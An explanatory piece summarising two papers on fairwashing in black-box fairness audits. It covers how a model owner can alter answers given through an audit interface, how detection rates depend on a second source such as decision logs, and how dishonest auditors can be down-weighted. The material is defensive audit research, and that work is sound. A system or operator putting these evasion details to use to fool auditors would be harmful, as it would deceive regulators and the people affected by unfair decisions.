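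*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies on a single interface controlled by the owner can't detect altered answers that satisfy the fairness test. Making the queries more realistic doesn't change this. An auditor also needs a second source, such as the website that ordinary customers use or a log of past decisions.

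The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In the paper's main experiment, on census records, the auditor had to infer each person's gender from a first name and was right 94.2% of the time. An honest owner would then produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and more than about 12 would be suspicious. When the simulated owner changed 32% of the negative answers for women to positive, the check detected it 70% of the time. The rate was presumably no higher because the owner changed only some women's answers. If 32% of *all* the compared answers had been false, there would have been about 43 mismatches, and the check would almost always have detected the changes.

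The auditor must estimate the normal rate of mismatches without the owner's help, because an owner who can inflate that estimate can disguise any number of false answers as ordinary noise. The paper also recommends that regulations give auditors access to the public-facing interface, since the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act currently focus on dedicated audit interfaces.

For a lender, logged decisions are probably the most useful second source. The auditor resubmits old applications and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. If the lender now changes 5% of answers at random, resubmitting 60 applications will reveal at least one change 95% of the time. The log has to record which version of the model made each decision, or an ordinary update will look like deception. The records should also come from a source the lender can't edit, such as the decision letters that applicants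 received.

An audit can also fail because an auditor is dishonest. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) consider several organisations that each test a model on their own confidential cases and share only the totals. They found that a single auditor working for the owner can make an unfair model look fair. Their safeguard gives less weight to an auditor whose successive reports are inconsistent. In tests on language models that classify text, it never let a moderately or very unfair model pass as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. For a tabular audit, a simpler precaution is to have a second organisation repeat a random part of the work with its own data.
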